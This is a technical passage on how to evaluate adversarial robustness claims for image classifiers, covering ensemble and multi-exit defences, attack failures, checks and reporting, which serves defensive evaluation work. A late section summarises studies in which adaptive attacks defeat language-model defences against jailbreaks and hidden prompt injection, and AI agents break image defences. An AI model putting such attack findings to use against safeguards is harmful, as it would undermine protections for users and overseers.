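In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built a defence that resembles a multi-exit network. It has a small linear classifier on each intermediate layer, but combines all the predictions into one answer instead of stopping early. The network receives each image at four widths (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels), with random noise, shifts and changes in contrast and colour.

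The defence relies on perturbations transferring poorly between layers. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one layer of a ResNet-152, accuracy at that layer fell to zero, but predictions from distant layers were often still correct. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mostly affected layers in the same group.

Averaging the logits would let one badly fooled layer outvote the others. To prevent this, the defence uses a rule called CrossMax:

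1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest value across the layers as its score.

To combine separate models of equal quality, CrossMax takes the median in the last step. This invented example uses three such models on a photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
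|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of logits | 2.5 | 3.67 | 0 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The mean gives "dog" because of the first model's extreme error, while CrossMax gives "cat".

CrossMax also hides gradients from the attacker. As long as two of the three models favour "cat", the score for "cat" is exactly 0, so a small change to the image doesn't affect it. The score for "dog" depends only on the third model. The gradients of these scores therefore give an attacker little information about how to fool the other two models.

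Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the *rand* version of AutoAttack. Their best system without adversarial training, which combined three of these networks, kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the leading models on RobustBench. Light adversarial training raised the defence's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%.

Their tables also suggest that AutoAttack's single check inflated these results. On a single CIFAR-100 network, AutoAttack counted 30.08% of images as surviving its two attacks, but the reported accuracy, measured by showing the attacked images to the network again, was 46.29%. This 16-point difference would be expected if many images had fooled the network on one random draw but not on the next.

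Zhang and colleagues, in a re-evaluation first posted as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), attribute the apparent robustness to the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions, which hide the gradients. They strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the earlier changes each time. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
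| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Adding transfer | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Adding EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Adding further changes | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD was already stronger than AutoAttack, by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Transferring perturbations from a substitute model to the defence, which helps when the defence's own gradients are poor, lowered accuracy by another 21 and 12 points. With only 100 images, each figure could be several points off, but the total drops of 50 and 34 points are far too large to be due to chance.

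These are corrected results. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because the bug made its perturbations too large. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255.

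Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under an attack that stayed within the budget. This preliminary result was for a stronger version of the defence than the one Zhang and colleagues tested, so it doesn't contradict their 13.8%.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. At a lecture, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, road for an altered image of a house and mountain for an altered image of the sea. This is weak evidence, since it covers two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes. But if such cases are common, some of these errors shouldn't count against the defence.

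### Ensembles that pick a model at random

Adaptive PGD, the standard attack on a randomised ensemble, raises the expected loss across the ensemble's models. Some papers abbreviate it to APGD, but it is unrelated to the Auto-PGD in AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows why this attack can fail even with exact gradients. For linear classifiers with two classes, let wᵢ be the weights of classifier i and αᵢ the probability that the defence uses it. With labels y of +1 or −1, the gradient of the expected loss is:

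gradient = −y · Σ over i of αᵢ · λᵢ · wᵢ

Each λᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current loss. Adaptive PGD therefore moves as if it were attacking one classifier with averaged weights, and that classifier may not exist in the ensemble.

For example, suppose two equally likely classifiers each have a margin of 0.9, each margin depends on a different pixel value, and the L2 budget is 1. Changing the first value by 1 lowers the first margin to −0.1, which fools that classifier and halves the expected accuracy. Dividing the budget equally changes each value by 0.71, so both margins fall only to 0.19 and neither classifier is fooled. But the mean cross-entropy loss is 0.60 when the budget is divided and 0.54 when it is all spent on the first value, so an attack that maximises the expected loss would divide the budget.

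A more thorough search for the highest expected loss can make the attack weaker. Against an ensemble of two ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10, basic adaptive PGD reduced accuracy to 61.10%, but only to 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with ten restarts.

ARC, the alternative that the paper proposes, judges each move by expected accuracy instead of expected loss. In each iteration, it goes through the models from the most to the least likely:

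1. Treat the model as linear near the current image and find the nearest decision boundary.
2. Add a move towards that boundary, scaled to try to fool this model despite the moves already made for the others.
3. Keep the new perturbation if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise.

For linear two-class models that all classify the image correctly, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them if such a perturbation exists within the budget. Adaptive PGD has no such guarantee. The guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, which aren't linear, but ARC was still much stronger than adaptive PGD in practice. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of an ensemble of two models and of a single adversarially trained model, with a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

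| Dataset | Single model, PGD | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The ensemble appears 11 to 15 points more robust than the single model under adaptive PGD, but it is less robust under ARC on all four datasets. The best policy under ARC was to use the adversarially trained first model every time, which removes the randomness.

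Training models to be vulnerable to different perturbations can make the overestimate worse. In one ensemble of three such models, each model kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations made for the others. Adaptive PGD left the ensemble with 43.36% accuracy, close to that of the single adversarially trained model, while ARC left it with 14.88%.

A later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, introduces ARC-R, a modified attack that was stronger than ARC and also beat EoT versions of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

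The original ARC results show that adaptive PGD is unreliable here, but they don't include AutoAttack, so they can't show how the two compare. Other work found AutoAttack effective on randomised ensembles, so randomness alone doesn't make it weak. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), AutoAttack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of its individual models, while standard PGD without EoT could fail when the models were diverse.

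### Which failures share the multi-exit cause

Diffusion purification is the closest match to the multi-exit reversal, because in both cases the attack's test for success differs from the one used in the results table. In *NEO-KD*, the attack's test was probably too strict, because it rejected images that fooled six of seven exits, while with a random purifier it is too lenient, because it accepts images that fool the system only occasionally. PGD avoids both problems because it never checks for success.

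The correction by Liu and colleagues makes the return-rule explanation for multi-exit networks more plausible. They removed a PGD lead of up to 11 points by changing how AutoAttack selected images, without strengthening its search. This result doesn't prove that a similar change would remove the 20-point lead in *NEO-KD*.

The defence that combines intermediate layers has a similar structure to a multi-exit network, but most of its overstated robustness comes from hidden gradients. PGD also overestimated the defence's accuracy until Zhang and colleagues modified the attack. In the multi-exit experiments, unmodified PGD gave much lower accuracy figures, so hidden gradients are a less likely explanation there.

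The main similarity between randomised ensembles and multi-exit networks is that the average loss in both can rise without causing more errors. This weakens PGD as well as AutoAttack.

A single lucky draw also can't explain the gaps on networks with confidence thresholds, such as the 20 points on L2W-DEN, because those networks are deterministic.

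## Choosing attacks, checking them and reporting the result

Many misleading robustness figures come from attacks that ran without an error message but optimized for a different goal from the one in the results table. Testers can prevent most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order, and a few quick checks catch many of the rest.

### The order of work

These seven steps suit any defence, whether it has one exit or several:

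1. Write the deployed decision as a function that takes an image and returns the system's answer.
2. Choose the success criterion, the reported metric, the norm and the budget.
3. Run PGD.
4. Run AutoAttack on the deployed decision.
5. Design and run an adaptive attack.
6. Combine the results of all the attacks image by image.
7. Report the combined figure, with the settings that another team would need to repeat the test.

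The deployed-answer function described earlier keeps a tester from accidentally attacking one set of exits and scoring another. For other defences, the function must also include any image processing. The developer should then stop changing the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, and compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. If the developer adjusts a threshold after seeing the result, the tester has to adapt the attack to the new system and start again.

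In most cases, the criterion and the metric should both be that the deployed answer is wrong. A table that also lists every exit needs a separate attack on each one, which multiplies the computing time by the number of exits. Every attack has to use the same norm and budget. Cina, Rony and colleagues, who built the AttackBench framework for comparing attacks, point out that papers show new attacks beating older ones in unfair comparisons, with different set-ups, code and computing budgets.

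PGD comes early because it takes little compute and has no success check that could be wrong. If each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query, 100 steps take 200 queries per image, so a tester can attack every exit in turn as well as their mean loss. Later attacks are compared with the PGD result, and one that leaves much higher accuracy needs an explanation. However, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD versions in the four most-used attack libraries return the last attempt even if an earlier one had fooled the model. On a deterministic system, the tester should check the deployed system's answer after every step and keep any attempt that succeeds.

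AutoAttack guards against badly chosen step sizes, vanishing cross-entropy gradients and, through Square Attack, useless gradients. The number of queries it makes depends on the model because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Among the 13 models that *Adversarial Frontiers* held back for testing, it averaged 192 queries per image on one it broke completely and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy under the L-infinity norm. These averages imply roughly 9,500 queries for each image that survives, almost fifty times as many as PGD with 100 steps.

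The adaptive attack targets weaknesses that neither general attack was designed to find, and it mostly requires the tester's time. For a multi-exit network, the tester uses a loss and search method that suit the inference rule.

Combining the results costs almost nothing if the tester has saved, for each attack and each image, whether the answer was still right. Let c_a(j) be 1 if the system is still right on image j after attack a, and 0 if it isn't. For N images:

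robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ over j of [ min over a of c_a(j) ]

When attacks are combined, an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. The combination should include plain PGD, which AutoAttack doesn't contain. If PGD beats AutoAttack on some model, the combined robust accuracy will be no higher than PGD's. The tester should still look for the reason for the reversal, because if AutoAttack failed to run properly, the result depends on PGD alone. For a system with a random exit, the tester should choose the strongest perturbation on one set of random draws and score it on fresh ones, so that lucky draws in the first set don't count as successes.

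### Checks that expose a misapplied attack

AutoAttack prints the robust accuracy after each of its four attacks, and the figure can only stay the same or fall. The tester should score the returned images again with the metric used in the results table and compare the result with the last printed figure. On a deterministic model, the two should agree exactly. If they don't, the attack's success test and the table's metric measure different things. The tester can also run APGD alone and score it the same way. It should fool the model on at most a few more images than the full AutoAttack does.

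Counting the images that AutoAttack changed gives another exact check. AutoAttack changes only the images that it breaks, so:

share of images changed = clean accuracy − robust accuracy

For a network with 84% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy, AutoAttack should have changed 38% of the images and returned the other 62% unchanged. A large share of unchanged images is a warning sign only when the tester uses the returned images to measure something else, such as each exit's accuracy.

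Pintor and colleagues list AutoAttack's return rule among the implementation errors they found, and warn that it gives flawed results when testers transfer the images to another model. A test that attacks one set of exits and scores another is a transfer test of this kind. Their warning was published a year before *NEO-KD* reported its reversal.

If the images are no longer available, the reader can check whether accuracy under attack rises and falls across the exits with clean accuracy, as the return rule predicts. A close match is a reason to ask for the images, but it does not prove an error.

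Running an attack with a very large budget tests how well it searches for errors. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. A deterministic classifier assigns that square a single class, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero for any classifier that predicts at least two classes. An attack that leaves 30% accuracy at these budgets has missed errors that must exist. A few hundred images are enough for this test, and trying several intermediate budgets will show whether accuracy falls steadily.

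Finally, the tester should measure the largest change to any pixel value in the returned images, which AutoAttack also prints. This check takes seconds and would have revealed the bug that let one re-evaluation exceed its perturbation budget many times over.

### Six indicators of attack failure

The checks above use only the final images. Pintor and colleagues also examine the search while it runs and propose six indicators, each tied to a known type of failure and a fix.

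| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in for the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies strongly between almost identical images | Average the loss over random draws or small random changes |
| Silent success | The last attempt fails although an earlier one succeeded | Return the best attempt |
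| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the search ends | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model under attack but not the complete defence | Include the complete defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the tester computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001:

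V = min( (1/100) · Σ over i of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

The indicator is triggered if V is at least 0.1, meaning that the loss differs by 10% or more on average. For incomplete optimisation, let B(t) be the best loss found by step t of n:

D = |B(n) − B(n − 10)| / ( max B − min B )

A value of at least 0.01 means that the last ten steps still produced 1% or more of the total improvement.

Checking the indicators in this order saves computing time. The tester checks the first two on about ten images before the main attack, because bad gradients would make the whole run useless. After the run, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If none of these explains a failed attack, the tester finally runs the unconstrained attack, again on a small sample.

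Pintor and colleagues tried this on defences with known faults, using 100 images for each. The k-winners-take-all model's accuracy was 67% under the original PGD test, 35% under APGD with cross-entropy, 28% under APGD with DLR and 9% under the repaired attack. The indicators for unstable predictions, silent success and incomplete optimisation had all pointed to faults in the original test.

APGD's two losses can also give very different results. Against a defence that rejects suspicious images, APGD left 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Against another such defence, it left 2% and 20%, because the model gave nearly equal scores to all classes and the DLR loss divides by a difference between scores. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, even with 100 images, and they show why a tester shouldn't reduce AutoAttack to a single loss.

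Failure of the unconstrained attack is a less precise warning sign. The attack failed on at least two of ten images for each of six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. For one of these models, by Stutz and colleagues, APGD left 90% accuracy and the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports 0.0% accuracy under the full AutoAttack for a model from the same team. For a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, the unconstrained attack failed on four or five of ten images, yet *Adversarial Frontiers* reports 61.9% accuracy for a model from that team under both AutoAttack and a newer set of attacks. The two papers may not have tested the same models, but the contrast suggests that these failures can't establish whether an accuracy figure is wrong, or by how much.

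On a multi-exit network, the tester has to compute the indicators with the reported metric. If an attack must fool all exits to succeed, the silent-success indicator stays off even when the attack discards an attempt that fooled six of seven exits. Checking each exit separately would reveal the discarded attempt. The transfer indicator is useful when the attacked exits differ from the one that answers, since it flags every image that fools the attacked exits but not the answering exit.

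### AutoAttack's own warnings

AutoAttack runs some checks automatically. Before the standard attack starts, it passes the same images through the model several times. If the outputs differ, it warns the user and recommends the version for randomised models. It also looks for gradient computations inside the model's forward pass, a sign that the defence solves an optimisation problem for each image, which AutoAttack's documentation calls a "dynamic" defence. It also warns the user if the model returns probabilities instead of logits, if some gradients are exactly zero, or if the dataset has too few classes for nine targeted attacks.

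Another warning appears at the end of the run if Square Attack has lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks. Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so it should rarely succeed where attacks with full access failed. A drop this large therefore suggests that the gradients are poor. Croce and colleagues added the warning after studying the k-winners-take-all model, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten further points.

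None of these AutoAttack warnings is designed for early exits. The check for "dynamic" defences looks for optimisation at inference, whereas the literature on multi-exit networks uses the word for networks that stop at different depths. A network with confidence thresholds can return the logits of the exit it used. Such a network is deterministic, has non-zero gradients and performs no optimisation at inference, so AutoAttack runs without a warning. The gradient still contains no information about how to push an image past a threshold to a weaker exit, so the absence of warnings is not evidence that AutoAttack suits the network.

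Random exits do trigger a warning, and Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should avoid randomness in white-box defences where they can. They find that making a defence deterministic simplifies its evaluation without weakening a defence that is truly robust. A developer who proposes random exits could therefore also test the average of the same exits. If averaging removes the robustness, the report should say that the robustness depends on an attacker having few tries.

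### A common test or a new attack for each defence

RobustBench was created because readers could not tell which defences worked. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, many of which reported robustness figures measured by the defence's own developers. An earlier site, RobustML, collected such claims and relied on outside researchers to attack them, but too few did. RobustBench runs the same test, AutoAttack, on every model, independently of the model's developers. This makes the figures comparable and requires little work from the developer of a new defence.

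RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero, models with any randomness and models that run an optimisation loop at inference, because AutoAttack is unreliable on them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and they plan to lift them if reliable standard tests appear. They also invite adaptive attacks on the listed models, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. They add that a high rank doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

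Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no fixed test is enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Almost all the original papers had already included an adaptive attack, but in many cases the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking how to change it for theirs.

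The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues start with ordinary gradient descent on the complete defence and add complications only when it fails. They look for the one or two components that the defence depends on and attack those. They also insist on a consistent loss, one whose higher values always indicate a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can return an image that the system still classifies correctly. The mean cross-entropy of several exits is inconsistent whenever the system uses the output of only one of them.

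Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, so they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Later work has weakened that conclusion. Yao, Bielik and colleagues observe that adaptive attacks consist of reusable parts, such as a loss, a search method and a way of handling non-differentiable components. Their program searches combinations of these parts for each defence, and it outperformed AutoAttack in tests on 24 defences. According to Pintor and colleagues, this improvement requires much more computation.

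Language models could automate more of the work, including reading the paper and the code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences without help. The first agent broke 75% of 24 simplified defences written for teaching, but 13% of 51 defences implemented in real research code. The best agent on the real code reached 21%. These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

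An automated search still needs a correct definition of success. If its code counts an attack as successful only when all seven exits are wrong, a better search will just get better at meeting the wrong condition. For multi-exit networks, the definition of success matters more than the choice between a standard and an adaptive attack. A threshold network satisfies all three of RobustBench's restrictions, but it still needs both kinds of test. AutoAttack gives a figure that readers can compare with those in other papers, and the adaptive attack tests the part of the decision that AutoAttack's gradients miss.

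### What newer sets of attacks add

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) ran a pool of attacks on 17 robust models to choose its attack sets. It built each set by repeatedly adding the attack that gave the largest improvement per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The attacks look for the smallest successful change, so one run gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

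At the standard budget, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-back models under the L2 norm, with accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. Under the L-infinity norm, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points better on average, so there is little reason to replace AutoAttack for the usual test at 8/255. When *Adversarial Frontiers* compared results over the whole range of budgets, the new sets looked better, matching or beating AutoAttack on ten of the 13 models.

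Model rankings change with the budget. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places under the L2 norm as the budget varied. A report on a new defence should therefore include results at a few budgets around the standard one, especially if the defence's lead is small.

*Adversarial Frontiers* also suggests saving time by first running the attacks that use the fewest queries. Extra queries can only lower a model's measured accuracy, so if a new defence already scores below an established one, the tester can reject it without running the rest. A new defence that scores higher still needs the remaining attacks, because it may look better after 4,000 queries but not after 12,000.

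The pool contains only attacks that use gradients, so it can't give a reliable result for defences that hide them.

### The same problem in language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) finds the same mistakes in defences for language models, which try to stop users from obtaining harmful answers or to stop instructions hidden in a document from taking control of the model. Developers often test these defences on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 such defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. The same precaution applies to image classifiers.

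In some studies the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On one language model, the average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

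*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) found a similar pattern in privacy attacks, where an attacker tries to infer which data went into training. One defence reduced the original attack's score to 0.548, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but an attack redesigned to counter the defence scored 0.694.

The comparison is limited because, as Nasr and colleagues note, simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far better than people can, whereas people still find attacks on language models that algorithms miss. Someone testing an image defence can therefore let code search for attacks and concentrate on defining the decision and the loss.

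### A worked report for a four-exit network

Suppose a developer has adversarially trained a four-exit network for CIFAR-10 that answers from the first sufficiently confident exit. The developer's report should compare it with an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same size because, as Tramèr and colleagues found, many defences that add something to adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone.

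The results below are invented and cover all 10,000 test images at 8/255. Accuracy is the percentage of deployed answers that are correct. "Newly broken" is the number of images broken by that row's attack but not by any attack in an earlier row.

| Attack on the four-exit network | Most queries per image | Accuracy | Newly broken | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 84.20 | – | 85.10 |
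| PGD-100, mean loss of all exits | 200 | 49.60 | 3,460 | 47.40 |
| PGD-100, each exit in turn | 800 | 47.90 | 240 | 47.10 |
| AutoAttack, checking the deployed answer | about 9,500 | 45.90 | 190 | 44.60 |
| Adaptive search for each exit's failure | 2,400 | 44.70 | 150 | 44.70 |
| Worst case for each image | about 12,900 | 43.80 | 4,040 in total | 44.50 |

The ordinary network has only one exit, so the attacks on it are ordinary PGD in the second row, PGD with four restarts in the third, and PGD aimed at each wrong class in the fifth.

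Below the table, the report should list the checks:

- AutoAttack changed 3,830 images, which equals the 8,420 that the network classified correctly at first minus the 4,590 that survived.
- APGD with cross-entropy left 47.20% accuracy on its own, more than the full AutoAttack.
- Square Attack broke eight images that the other three attacks had missed, or 0.08 points, so it triggered no warning.
- No value changed by more than 8/255.
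- With a budget of 1, accuracy on 500 images was 0%.

The report should also give the thresholds, the loss and number of steps for each attack, the random seeds, and the share of images that each exit classified before and after the attack. The developer should publish the trained model and the perturbed images as well as the code, because others may not be able to run the code. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run the defences from 211 papers with public code, they got only 46 to work. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

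The table supports this sentence: "On the CIFAR-10 test set, against an attacker who knows the model and its thresholds and may change each value by up to 8/255, the network classifies at most 43.8% of images correctly." "At most" is necessary because a better attack could lower the figure. For new images of the same kind, sampling error adds about one percentage point in either direction, and it would add about three if the test set had only 1,000 images.

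The table doesn't support a claim that either network is more robust, because the final gap is only 0.7 points. Reporting only the first PGD attack would have shown the four-exit network ahead by 2.2 points.
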